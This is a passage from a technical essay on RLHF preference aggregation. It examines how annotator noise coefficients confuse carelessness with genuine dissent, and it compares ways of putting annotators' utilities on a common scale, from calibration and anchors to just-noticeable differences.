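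Most dissenters agree with the majority about some things. Let g be an annotator's own utility gap on a pair and d the fitted reward gap. When gaps are small, the best coefficient for that annotator is approximately

β × Σgd / Σd²,

summed over the pairs they labelled. If their gaps are as large overall as the fitted ones, this equals β × ρ, where ρ measures how closely their preferences match the reward. It is 1 for identical preferences, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A careful annotator with β = 3 and ρ = 1/6 therefore gets a coefficient of 0.5, the same as a hurried annotator who shares the majority's values exactly.

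### Counting votes backwards

Some methods deliberately allow negative coefficients. Shejole and colleagues restrict the coefficient to between −1 and 1, and describe an annotator at 0 as a spammer and one at −1 as adversarial. Their formula gives a negative value to anyone who consistently prefers answers with a low fitted reward, whatever the reason.

Hosseini and colleagues analyse negative coefficients in more detail. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, trains simulated robots on several experts' comparisons of the robots' movements. It fits one shared reward, R, and gives each expert a signed coefficient, called trust, in place of β. If R is held fixed, an expert's trust rises when their labels agree with R and falls, eventually below zero, when their labels oppose it. Random labels move trust back towards zero on average.

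The method sets the scale by dividing every trust value by the largest one in absolute size, so the most trusted expert always has a value of 1 or −1. It also weights each label so that its influence on the reward is proportional to the square of the expert's trust. This helps suppress experts who guess, but it also makes experts who partly disagree with the others lose influence faster.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the labels determine the reward and the trust values, up to a common rescaling, under two conditions:

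- A chain of labelled pairs connects every item to every other.
- A chain of shared pairs connects every expert to every other. Two experts are linked if both labelled the same pair and its two items differ in reward.

Experts with zero trust don't count towards either condition. The proof uses the fact that each expert's choices determine the reward gaps up to a factor that may differ between experts. When two experts label the same pair, their factors must be equal, and the chain extends this to all experts. Any other solution therefore has the form R′ = aR + c, with every trust value divided by a. Setting the largest trust value to 1 or −1 leaves only a = 1 or a = −1. The second option reverses the reward's ordering and the sign of every trust value.

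The theorem assumes, but doesn't show, that all experts in a group judge by the same reward, either correctly or in reverse. It also doesn't cover the paper's own experiments, in which each expert labels a separate set of pairs. In those experiments, only the shared neural network connects the experts' labels, and the paper acknowledges that this connection doesn't prove identifiability.

The choice between the two signs depends on how training begins. In the stabilized version, the reward starts at zero for everything, so the first step weights the experts almost equally. The standard version starts with a large random reward and gives more weight to experts who happen to agree with it. The table shows how often each version found the intended reward in 200 runs, counting a run as successful if the learned and true rewards correlated above 0.5.

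| Simulated experts | Standard | Stabilized |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 62.5% | 0% |

In the second row, the stabilized version gave the reliable experts an average trust of about 0.84 and the adversary about −0.84. In the third, it learned the adversaries' reward and reversed the labels of the one reliable expert. The paper calls this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee", and tests of all 66 possible mixtures of ten experts confirmed that the outcome depends on the majority. The 99% success rate mentioned earlier comes from the groups in these tests with a reliable majority. The stabilized version did little better than chance with equal numbers of reliable experts and adversaries, and failed when adversaries were in the majority.

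The method works well on robot tasks when most annotators are reliable. In one manipulation task with one adversary among four experts, it reached a success rate of about 85%, while a method that gave everyone equal trust stayed near zero. On a walking task with only 500 comparisons, replacing one of three random experts with an adversary raised the average score from 263 to 533, because reversed labels carry information and random ones don't. Adversaries who reversed only some of their labels ended up with a trust near zero or slightly positive. If an "adversary" is really an annotator with different values, labeling more consistently makes the method more effective at learning the opposite of what they prefer.

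### Why an adversary and a dissenter look the same

In the example with three annotators, the third picks C over A 88% of the time. They may prefer C. Or they may share the majority's preference for A but mark the worse answer, because they misread the instructions or want to sabotage the project. It may also be that only the third annotator is labelling correctly and the other two are marking the worse answer.

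The first two explanations are mathematically equivalent because

σ(−1 × [r(a) − r(b)]) = σ(1 × [(−r(a)) − (−r(b))]).

An annotator with the majority's reward r and a coefficient of −1 gives every label with the same probability as an annotator with the opposite reward, −r, and a coefficient of 1. Reversing the reward and every annotator's coefficient at once also leaves these probabilities unchanged. Neither collecting more labels nor repeating questions can therefore show which of the three explanations is true.

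A developer can use outside information, for example by asking annotators to explain their choices or by including questions with known answers. An annotator who reliably picks Cyril Ramaphosa as the South African president is probably not marking the worse answer on purpose.

A single signed coefficient can't use this evidence. Suppose two-thirds of an annotator's pairs are poems, where their taste is the reverse of the majority's, and one-third are factual questions, where they agree with everyone. If β = 1 and every utility gap is 1, they side with the majority on 42% of their labels overall, and the fit gives them a coefficient of about −0.31. The negative sign reverses their factual labels too, so their votes for Ramaphosa count as votes for Jacob Zuma.

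### Estimating preferences and expertise together

A developer can avoid some of these errors by letting both preferences and consistency vary between people. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) tested this with simulated people who steered a robot through a map. The map had roads with a preferred direction, slow zones, busy areas and places to avoid. A person who drives through a busy area may be bad at steering, or may not mind the traffic. The study therefore defines expertise as how well people's actions serve their own objectives.

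The researchers compared two ways of estimating a person's expertise from 20 demonstrations. The first also inferred the person's preferences, choosing from 5 to 20 candidates. The second assumed the same, incorrect preferences for everyone. The first method's estimates were closer to the truth, especially for people with high or medium expertise. Both methods identified people with low expertise, but neither could tell the two lowest levels apart. When the researchers doubled the number of demonstrations for this group, only the first method's estimates improved, because more data can't correct the error of treating a difference in preferences as a lack of skill.

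The setup made joint estimation easier than it would be with real annotators. It required the preference weights to be positive and add up to 1, which fixed their scale and made it possible to estimate the noise level from the demonstrations. In the main comparison, the person's true preferences were always among the candidates. When neither the true preferences nor the true expertise level was among the candidates, the average error in estimated expertise tripled. Allowing preferences to vary therefore helps only if the model can represent something close to what the person wants.

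### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Many developers remove inconsistent annotators instead of estimating their coefficients, and this can silence dissenters in the same way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. According to the abstract, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts and shifted the mean rating by more than 13 points.

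The appendix gives counts instead of a percentage. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% figure could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or both counts together out of about 150. If it combines both counts, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts.

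The 13-point figure is the difference between the two halves' average ratings (13.19 points). If the halves are equally large, removing one shifts the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

Whether these changes are improvements depends on what "inconsistent" means here. The researchers took the variance of each person's ratings of prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, and divided it by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 90 gets a low score and counts as consistent. Someone who rates a request for instructions high and a question about warning signs low gets a higher score, even though both people might give exactly the same ratings again a month later.

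People with higher inconsistency scores also rated prompts as less harmful (correlation −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be permissive. Another explanation is that people who judge each prompt on its details find fewer of them harmful, in which case the filter removes a point of view along with any noise. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics predicted almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't single out any of the groups the researchers measured, but people with the same background can still disagree about harm. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

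### When a low estimate does reflect carelessness

There is good evidence that many unusual labels are mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at PRISM annotators who had rated the same exchange more than once. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's prompt. Neither case seems to reflect a minority taste. These examples come from 44 cases that the researchers selected for their large rating differences, so they don't show how common such lapses are.

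In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled how pairs of sentences were logically related, explained each label, and then reviewed their own labels and one another's. They rejected at least one of their own labels on 188 of 500 items, and at least one of a colleague's on 258. A person's rejection of their own label is better evidence of a mistake, because a colleague may read the sentences differently. The items came from a collection chosen for disagreement, so the error rate on ordinary items is probably lower. Even so, treating every unusual label as a sincere minority view would preserve many errors.

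How often an annotator disagrees with others doesn't show whether their labels are noisy or reflect a different view. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) had five people look for arguments with unstated premises in political texts. The most frequent dissenter disagreed with the majority of the other four up to twelve times as often as the most conformist annotator, and this pattern was stable across contexts. A consistent minority interpretation could produce this pattern, but so could consistently careless reading. A low estimated rationality coefficient may also reflect too little data, as Huang and colleagues found for annotators with very few labels.

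### Repeated questions

The simplest way to distinguish disagreement with the fitted reward from noise is to ask annotators the same question twice, because this compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones. Consider a careful annotator (β = 3) who shares the reward's preference on half of the pairs and has the opposite preference on the other half. If the utility gap is 1 for every pair, this person matches the reward's ranking 50% of the time and gets an estimated coefficient of zero, the same as someone tossing a coin. But when asked again, they give the same answer 91% of the time, compared with 50% for the person tossing a coin.

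Two studies with repeated ratings found opposite patterns. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators re-rated some of the images five months later. Their new ratings correlated at 0.79 with their own earlier ones, compared with about 0.67 between different annotators, which suggests lasting differences between people. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators re-rated the subjectivity of 250 texts. Their second ratings correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first ratings. Both annotators had changed their judgments or their understanding of the task, so it would have been wrong to model their first-round differences as fixed preferences.

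Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, and at least 15 to 20 items per person, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. With 20 repeats at a utility gap of 1, the careful annotator's self-agreement has a standard error of about 6 percentage points around 91%, and the hurried one's about 11 points around 53%. This is usually enough to tell them apart. In the researchers' example, the repeats add $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000.

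As earlier examples showed, though, close pairs can also produce a low score, and a consistent mistake can produce a high one.

### Fitting each annotator separately

A developer can also check whether an annotator's choices follow a ranking of their own. With three answers, the simplest sign of noise is a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Someone who labels all three pairs at random produces a cycle a quarter of the time. A careful annotator with gaps of 1, 1 and 2 does so about once in 220 sets. An equally careful annotator with the reverse ranking produces cycles at the same rate, because reversing every choice in a cycle produces another cycle. The test is much weaker for hurried annotators, who produce cycles 21% of the time, nearly as often as random labeling does.

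With enough labels, the developer can also apply the earlier test on held-out choices to a single person. For the careful annotator who agrees with the majority on half of the pairs, an accurate personal reward predicts 95% of the held-out choices, while the shared reward predicts 50%. For someone who guesses, both predict 50%. The comparison can therefore identify an annotator who consistently departs from the shared reward. It can't show why they do so, since a personal reward would fit a deliberate saboteur's choices equally well.

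### Looking for groups of dissenters

Most annotators supply too few labels to fit a reliable model to each one, but those who disagree with the majority may resemble one another. After fitting a shared reward, a developer can examine the residuals, the differences between the actual labels and the predicted probabilities. Two annotators' residuals will be unrelated if their errors are random and independent, but will tend to have the same sign on the same pairs if they share a minority taste.

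If the fit gives two annotators coefficients of zero, it predicts that they will agree on half of their shared pairs. Two careful dissenters with the same taste will actually agree on 91% of pairs with a gap of 1, and a few dozen labels are enough to make the discrepancy obvious. Two hurried dissenters will agree on only 53%, and it takes about 1,100 shared pairs to separate that from 50% by two standard errors. People who hold a minority view and also label noisily are therefore the easiest to mistake for guessers.

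*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divided the variation in a set of labels from real annotators into several sources and found that certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or consistently diverged. In that case study, stable differences between people explained the disagreement better than random variation around one correct answer.

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, used these patterns to find a minority without knowing its size or members. Their method measures how strongly every two users' labels vary together. If all users judge by the same standard and make independent errors, the covariance between users i and j, with labels coded as +1 and −1, is

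(2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1),

where p_i is user i's chance of picking the better option and either option is equally likely to be better. The main pattern in the full table of covariances, its leading eigenvector, then gives each user a weight that reflects their accuracy. The researchers used these weights to combine everyone's labels, and also to look for groups.

In one simulation, 15 users compared the movements of a hopping robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. Early in the robot's training, a threshold near zero separated the two groups' weights. With 110 users in the majority and 40 in the minority, a standard clustering method found both groups from the weights alone. Combining the labels within each group then reproduced the majority's preferences perfectly and the minority's with an error of about 1%. In a fit that only estimates reliability,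 the minority's low weights would have been a reason to discard its labels.

Later in training, the robot had learned to move forward and jump high at the same time. Its better movements pleased both groups, so their labels no longer disagreed and the method found only one group, although the users still had different goals. Whether a developer finds a minority thus depends on which options people compare. The method also requires every user to label every pair, and Chhan and colleagues tested it only on simulated feedback.

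Other methods build group differences into the model. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates each annotator's competence and the labels each subpopulation would give, so it can discount spam without treating a group's consistent disagreement as error. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examines how many annotators are needed to attribute disagreement to particular groups. Estimates improved markedly up to about 20 annotators per item and only slightly after that. Most preference datasets have far fewer labels per pair, so a developer would have to collect extra labels on a smaller set of pairs.

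Annotators with similar residuals may share a bad habit instead of a preference, such as always choosing the longer answer without reading it. A lone dissenter has no group to be compared with, so the developer has to rely on that person's repeated answers and individual model fit.

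## Ways to put annotators on a common scale

Fitting a separate reward function to each annotator preserves a dissenter's preferences, but each fitted function has its own unit. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge three answers, A, B and C. Ana's utilities are 1, 0 and −1, with a rationality coefficient of 3. Ben's are −2, 0 and 2, with a coefficient of 0.5. Ben's preferences are the reverse of Ana's and twice as strong.

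| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's utilities | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ben's utilities | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of utilities | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ana's fit | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Ben's fit | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of fits | 2 | 0 | −2 |

C has the highest total utility, but A has the highest total when the fits are added. To correct this, a developer could multiply Ben's fit by some number m before adding it to Ana's. A's total is then 3 − m and C's is m − 3, so A wins if m is below 3 and C wins if it is above 3. The correct multiplier is 6, the ratio of Ana's coefficient to Ben's. The developer could not learn this ratio even from unlimited labels, because choices determine only the product of β and utility.

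### Dividing each fit by its spread

The simplest remedy is to divide each person's fitted utilities by their standard deviation, which is 2.45 for Ana and 0.82 for Ben. This is equivalent to setting m = 3, so all three answers tie at zero.

Let SD stand for the standard deviation over the answers. Then

β_i u_i / SD(β_i u_i) = u_i / SD(u_i).

The method cancels the coefficient, but it also cancels the real intensity of the person's preferences. Ben would tie with Ana whether his utilities were −200, 0 and 200 or he hardly cared. The method gives correct totals only if everyone's utilities are equally spread out. A developer may still adopt it as a rule for giving people equal influence, but it provides no evidence about who cares more.

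The result also depends on which answers are in the set. If we add a fourth answer, D, which Ana detests (−5) and Ben finds neutral (0), Ana's standard deviation rises and her normalized gap between A and C shrinks to 0.88. Ben's gap is 2.83, so C wins. If instead Ben detests D (−10) and Ana finds it neutral, the two gaps swap and A wins. The choice between A and C therefore depends on an answer that neither person would choose. Giving everyone the same range between their best and worst answers, which economists call relative utilitarianism, has the same weakness.

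### Calibration on a known reward

Calibration measures each person's consistency on a separate task where the developer sets the reward, as Ghosal and colleagues did with coloured grids. Suppose Ana and Ben earn points for choosing the better of two routes. When the routes differ by one point, Ana picks the better one 95% of the time and Ben 62%, which gives log-odds of about 3 and 0.5. Dividing each person's fit by their log-odds gives m = 6, so C wins.

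Dividing by the calibration coefficient assumes that a point is worth the same to both annotators. If person i values a point at v_i, the calibration task measures β_i v_i, and dividing the fitted β_i u_i by it cancels β_i and leaves u_i/v_i, which is utility measured in points. If a point matters twice as much to Ben as to Ana, he will choose routes more consistently, his estimated coefficient will be 1 instead of 0.5, and m will fall to 3, which is a tie.

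Calibration also assumes that people are as consistent on the calibration task as on the real one. Ben may rush through long texts but compare coloured routes as carefully as Ana. His estimated coefficient is then 3, the same as hers, and m is 1, so the calibration does not correct for his rushing. The best calibration task would therefore resemble the real one, but developers rarely know the true utility gap between two essays or poems.

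Even when both assumptions hold, the estimates are imprecise. After 100 calibration judgments at a gap of one point, the standard error is about 0.47 for Ana's coefficient and 0.21 for Ben's. The estimates are still precise enough to pick C here most of the time, since C wins as long as Ben's estimated coefficient is less than a third of Ana's. But Ben's corrected utilities could easily be off by 40%.

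### Anchors

Anchors fix points on the utility scale itself. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two of them. In their model, the utility of an answer follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, both of which can differ between answers. The first answer beats the second with probability

Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

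where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As with β and utility, comparisons alone can't determine the common scale of r and s.

The researchers therefore add a second kind of label, which records whether an answer clears a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. These correspond roughly to the boundaries between bad, normal and good. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of clearing them, and z₁ and z₂ are the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then

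s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer clears the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so r and s both equal 1. In simulations, the model with anchors recovered the means and standard deviations, while models trained only on comparisons did not. It also outperformed the alternatives on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed.

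A developer could use the same idea to find each annotator's coefficient. Suppose people compare an answer with a threshold as they would compare it with another answer of that value. The log-odds that they say it clears the threshold are β_i[u_i − τ], so the log-odds at two thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ differ by β_i(τ₂ − τ₁). With thresholds at −1 and 1, Ana says 95% of the time that answer B clears the low one and 5% of the time that it clears the high one. Ben's figures are 62% and 38%. The differences in log-odds are about 6 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Dividing by the distance of 2 between the thresholds gives the correct coefficients, 3 and 0.5.

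However, this works only if both annotators mean the same thing by "good". If Ben's thresholds are really at −2 and 2, his estimated coefficient is 1 and the vote is tied again. Someone who cares more about answers may well have thresholds further apart, and we could not tell this from the labels.

The method of Fang and colleagues does not go this far, because its anchors describe answers, not annotators. A large s can mean that people disagree about an answer or that they judge it erratically. If Ana and Ben supplied equal numbers of threshold labels and the developer pooled them, 69% would put A above −1 and 34% above 1. The formulas then give A a mean of 0.09 and, by symmetry, C a mean of −0.09, so A still wins.

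In the experiments on the four datasets, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or a language model, not from the annotators. The model scored each answer, and the researchers set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. This gives the rewards a definite unit, but that unit comes from the scorer and does not measure how strongly Ana or Ben feels.

### A common good as the unit

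A developer could instead measure everyone's preferences against something everyone wants. Suppose people can get their preferred answer by waiting longer, and Ana and Ben each lose one unit of utility per minute of waiting. Ana would then wait up to 2 extra minutes to get A instead of C, and Ben would wait up to 4 extra minutes to get C instead of A.

The developer finds these limits by lengthening the wait until the person picks each option half the time. The utility gap is then zero whatever the person's coefficient β, so the limits don't depend on β, although noisy annotators need more trials to locate them.

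Caradonna and Raines (2026) turn this into a general theory in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. They define a common unit as a good for which adding t units raises everyone's utility by t, whatever they already have. The good can be abstract, such as a rule for shifting probability from bad outcomes to good ones. Everyone must prefer more of it to less, and adding the same amount to two options must never reverse anyone's preference between them.

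They also show that a common unit may not exist. If no change from some starting point would please everybody, none of the goods can serve as the unit there. This happens with Ana and Ben, because any change in the chances of getting A, B or C that pleases one displeases the other. Their unit has to come from outside the three answers, as waiting time does.

If a common unit exists, Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who meets four conditions must rank options by the sum of utilities:

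- The planner uses only differences in utility, measured in the common unit.
- The ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.
- If an option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, the planner prefers it.
- It makes no difference which person has which utilities.

If several units qualify, the proof does not show which one is right. For preferences over lotteries, some units lead to a weighted sum of expected utilities, others to relative utilitarianism, and others to maximizing the product of people's gains over the worst outcome. These rules can rank the same options differently. Caradonna and Raines add that they make no claim about what people actually feel.

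The choice of unit matters just as much for Ana and Ben. If Ben is busy and loses 4 units of utility per minute of waiting instead of 1, he will wait only one minute for C. Ana will still wait two minutes for A, so A wins. Using money as the unit has a similar effect, because a dollar is worth less utility to a rich person than to a poor one, so the rich person will pay more for the same gain in utility.

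### Asking how strong a preference is

Annotators can also report the strength of a preference directly. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that alignment needs such reports. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice will each make an answer win almost every comparison with the original, so the fitted utility gaps will be similar. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm using only the direction of each preference can always find the chatbot a person likes best, because two people may agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most.

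Researchers asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. Stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing an answer. The researchers then compared ordinary direct preference optimization with a version that trains the chatbot to match the stated amounts.

In the most direct test, labellers also compared two models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred overall. Training on stated amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary training. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

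The results were more mixed when the researchers trained a full chatbot on the real judgments. On held-out pairs, the two methods picked the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% with stated amounts and 51.1% without). When pairs were weighted by the stated amounts, the new method did better (56.7% against 52.8%), but it did worse on differences of style. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 3.8% to 5.9%.

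These are good results for weighing one person's preferences against each other, but the method doesn't compare people. Before training, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of that labeller's amounts. This rescaling is harmless for one person, and they say they want to serve a single preference, the developer's. With several people, it again removes differences in intensity between them. If Ana would pay $2 to get A instead of C and Ben would pay $4 to get C instead of A, dividing by the standard deviation produces a tie.

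C would win if the amounts were left undivided, but the developer would then have to assume that a dollar is worth the same to everyone and that people report amounts honestly. The labellers only stated what they would pay, so they could exaggerate without losing any money. A rating scale from 0 to 100 avoids differences in wealth, but if everyone uses the whole scale, everyone's ratings have the same range. Ana would rate the three answers 100, 50 and 0, Ben would rate them 0, 50 and 100, and the answers would tie again.

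### Response times

People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response times might show who cares more. *ResponseRank* uses response times to train reward models, but compares them only among decisions by the same annotator or within some other similar group, because some people are faster than others.

The method sorts each group's comparisons from fastest to slowest, then fits a single utility function in which faster decisions should have larger utility gaps. A fixed zero at the end of each list pushes the gap in favour of each chosen answer above zero. In simulations where groups differed in speed, the method needed only 61–83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Shuffling the response times confirmed that the improvement came from the information in them.

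The order of a person's decision times shows the relative strength of that person's preferences. Ana and Ben should both decide fastest between A and C, because that pair has the largest utility gap for each of them. If Ben cared 100 times as much about everything, the order of his decision times would stay the same.

Using the times themselves instead of their order would not solve the problem. The drift–diffusion model, which generated some of the simulated data for ResponseRank, describes a decision as evidence that accumulates until it reaches a boundary. Let v be the average speed at which evidence accumulates and a the distance to the boundary, with the noise in the evidence set to 1. The log-odds of choosing the better answer are then 2av, and the average decision time is (a/v) × tanh(av). From the log-odds and the average time, a developer can calculate v and a separately, and so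 distinguish a cautious annotator (large a) from one with clear evidence (large v).

But the drift rate v combines the utility gap with how quickly the person extracts evidence from a text. Suppose Ana and Ben each take two seconds to decide between A and C, with log-odds of 6 and 2. Then v is 1.22 for Ana and 0.62 for Ben, although Ben's utility gap is twice as large as Ana's. To compare their utility gaps using v, the developer would have to assume that both read and judge equally efficiently, but β was supposed to measure that efficiency.

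### Voting over personal reward models

Other methods avoid the problem by discarding scale. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) fits a reward model for each annotator with β = 1 and uses a selection of these models as a jury. To save resources, each model is a weighted combination of a few shared reward functions. The chatbot generates several candidate answers, each model on the jury ranks them, and a voting rule selects the winner.

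A ranking has no scale, so it doesn't depend on β. Ana's model ranks the answers A, B, C and Ben's ranks them C, B, A, so each answer gets two points under the Borda rule. Three people like Ben would outvote two like Ana, whatever their values of β.

The drawback is that a strong preference counts no more than a slight one, so the chatbot in the earlier example would leave out the Pell Grants. Freedman notes that the choice of voting rule can change the result substantially, and mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the least popular answer. One reason for this choice is that language models often produce several nearly identical answers, which can split their supporters' votes under some other rules.

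Noise also affects annotators' influence again if they supply few labels. Suppose Ana and Ben each compare A with B five times, and each person's vote follows the majority of their own labels. Ana's vote is wrong about 0.1% of the time, and Ben's is wrong 12% of the time. Averaged over many such votes, Ben would have about three-quarters of Ana's influence. That is much closer to equal influence than the one-third he has when the fits are summed directly, and the gap shrinks with more labels.

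### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) keeps a single reward function for everyone but changes how developers fit it. They choose the reward whose ranking agrees with as many labels as possible, regardless of the size of the predicted reward gap, instead of matching choice frequencies. They don't need to know who gave which label.

The method assumes that people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average. If the average utility gap between two answers is zero, people who lean one way then balance those who lean the other way, and each answer gets half of the labels. Raising the average gap in the first answer's favour raises everyone's chance of choosing it. The majority therefore always favours the answer with the higher average utility, and the paper proves that the sign estimator recovers this ranking. If utilities are weighted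 sums of features, the error in the direction of the weights shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3) for n labels, which is slower than the usual n^(−1/2).

Aouad and colleagues derive a formula that gives more decisive people smaller weights in pooled fits where the differences between answers' features are normally distributed. As people become more decisive, their weight shrinks at the same rate as the utilities it multiplies grow, so their influence levels off, as in the earlier examples. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the fit ignores the most decisive people entirely.

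The researchers tested the estimator on 200 simulated people based on interviews with real ones. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each person was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted personal utilities to these probabilities and treated the average utilities as the truth. With 200,000 labels, the angle between the estimated and true weights was 41° for the sign estimator and 63° for the pooled fit. The sign estimator disagreed with the true ranking about 8% of the time, compared with 12% for the pooled fit. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method seems fairly robust to violations of it.

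But the researchers fitted everybody's utilities with the same noise scale, so their "true" average is an average of fitted utilities. Ana and Ben are equally common, so they are symmetric around their average and the symmetry assumption holds exactly. Ana picks A over C 99.8% of the time and Ben does so 12% of the time, which gives A 56% of the labels. The sign estimator therefore ranks A first. That ranking matches the average of their fitted utilities, where A leads C by 2, but not the average of their actual utilities, where C leads by 1. The method corrects the distortion caused by the curved choice function but not the difference in coefficients.

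### Noise as the unit of utility

An older tradition in economics uses a person's noise as the unit of utility, whereas the remedies above try to remove the noise or work around it. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth suggested counting utility in just-noticeable differences, the smallest improvements a person can detect. Psychologists usually set this threshold at the difference people identify correctly 75% of the time.

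In the Boltzmann-rational model, σ(β × gap) equals 0.75 when the gap is ln 3/β, or about 1.1/β. Ana's just-noticeable difference is therefore 0.37 and Ben's is 2.2. A and C are 5.5 just-noticeable differences apart for Ana and 1.8 for Ben, so A wins. Dividing a person's utility by their just-noticeable difference gives β_i u_i/ln 3, which is the fitted utility divided by about 1.1. Edgeworth's proposal therefore requires adding up the separate fits, with m = 1. A threshold of 90% would double everyone's just-noticeable difference and leave the ranking the same.

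Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive this rule from two premises. The first is that people can't perceive very small differences. In the psychologist Duncan Luce's example, nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but anyone can taste the difference once enough grains are added. Person i strictly prefers one option to another only when its utility is higher by more than a threshold δ_i. The number of thresholds that fit between the utilities of two options then measures how far apart the options are for that person.

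Their second premise, Consistency, concerns changes that affect one person while everyone else's situation stays exactly the same. Society should strictly prefer such a change if and only if the affected person does. One noticeable step for Ana must then be one noticeable step for society, and so must one noticeable step for Ben. The social ranking therefore follows the sum of u_i/δ_i. (The abstract calls the weights proportional to the just-noticeable differences, but the theorem uses their inverse.)

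Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson?*, had reached the same rule from a different premise, that society should prefer an option if at least half of the people strictly prefer it and nobody strictly prefers the alternative. If a change gives half the population the largest gain they can't notice and the other half the largest loss they can't notice, society must be indifferent to it, because it would have to favour the change if the gain were slightly larger and oppose it if the loss were slightly larger. One person's just-unnoticeable gain therefore offsets another's just-unnoticeable loss. Ng (1990) argues that repeating such exchanges leads to an unweighted sum of utilities measured in these steps.

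Ben picks B over A only 73% of the time, just below the threshold, so he doesn't count as preferring B. Ana clearly prefers A, so under Ng's premise society must prefer A to B. Similarly, Ben doesn't count as preferring C to B, while Ana prefers B, so society must prefer B to C. The social ranking is therefore A, B, C, the same as Ana's, although Ben loses twice what Ana gains at each step.

In a later comparison of the two papers, Ng shows that their conclusions are equivalent. Argenziano and Gilboa call their rule weighted because they allow people's utilities to have different thresholds, while Ng calls his unweighted because he sets every threshold to 1 from the start. Ng also points out that Consistency assumes people care only about what they themselves receive. That assumption is a serious limitation for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answers, since it can't change Ana's answer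 while holding Ben's fixed. Ng proposes holding other people's utilities fixed instead, but then choice data alone are no longer enough.

### Whether finer judges should count for more

The main objection to just-noticeable differences is that people who discriminate more finely get more influence. Suppose Ben struggles to read the answers on his screen and then buys glasses that raise his coefficient from 0.5 to 3. He now finds 11 noticeable steps between A and C instead of 1.8, and C wins, even though he wants the same answers as before and cares no more about getting them.

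One reply is that people with greater need are often more sensitive. Argenziano and Gilboa note that a disabled person will notice every extra 100 metres between a parking space and the entrance, while a healthy person may not. A poor person likewise notices the loss of $100 more than a rich person does. In these cases, counting noticeable differences agrees with most people's moral intuitions. But the disabled person and the poor person notice more because the distance or the money matters more to them, whereas Ben's glasses only help him see. When annotators judge texts, haste, fatigue, poor eyesight and unfamiliarity with the subject affect the coefficient without changing how much the choice matters.

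A more radical reply is to reject the example. If utility has no meaning beyond what choices reveal, it makes no sense to say Ben's utilities are −2, 0 and 2 with a coefficient of 0.5. He simply has 1.8 noticeable steps between A and C. This position is coherent, but it implies that paying annotators a bonus for careful work makes their preferences matter more. It also makes it hard to call a misclick a mistake, because the error becomes part of the measure of how much the person cares.

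The objection only partly applies to Ng's version because he, like Edgeworth, is concerned with the smallest perceivable increment of happiness. Someone can be good at telling two essays apart without feeling finer differences in pleasure. Ben's glasses therefore give him more weight only if they also make him more sensitive to how happy he feels. However, labels then no longer measure the relevant unit, since they record how well people tell texts apart.

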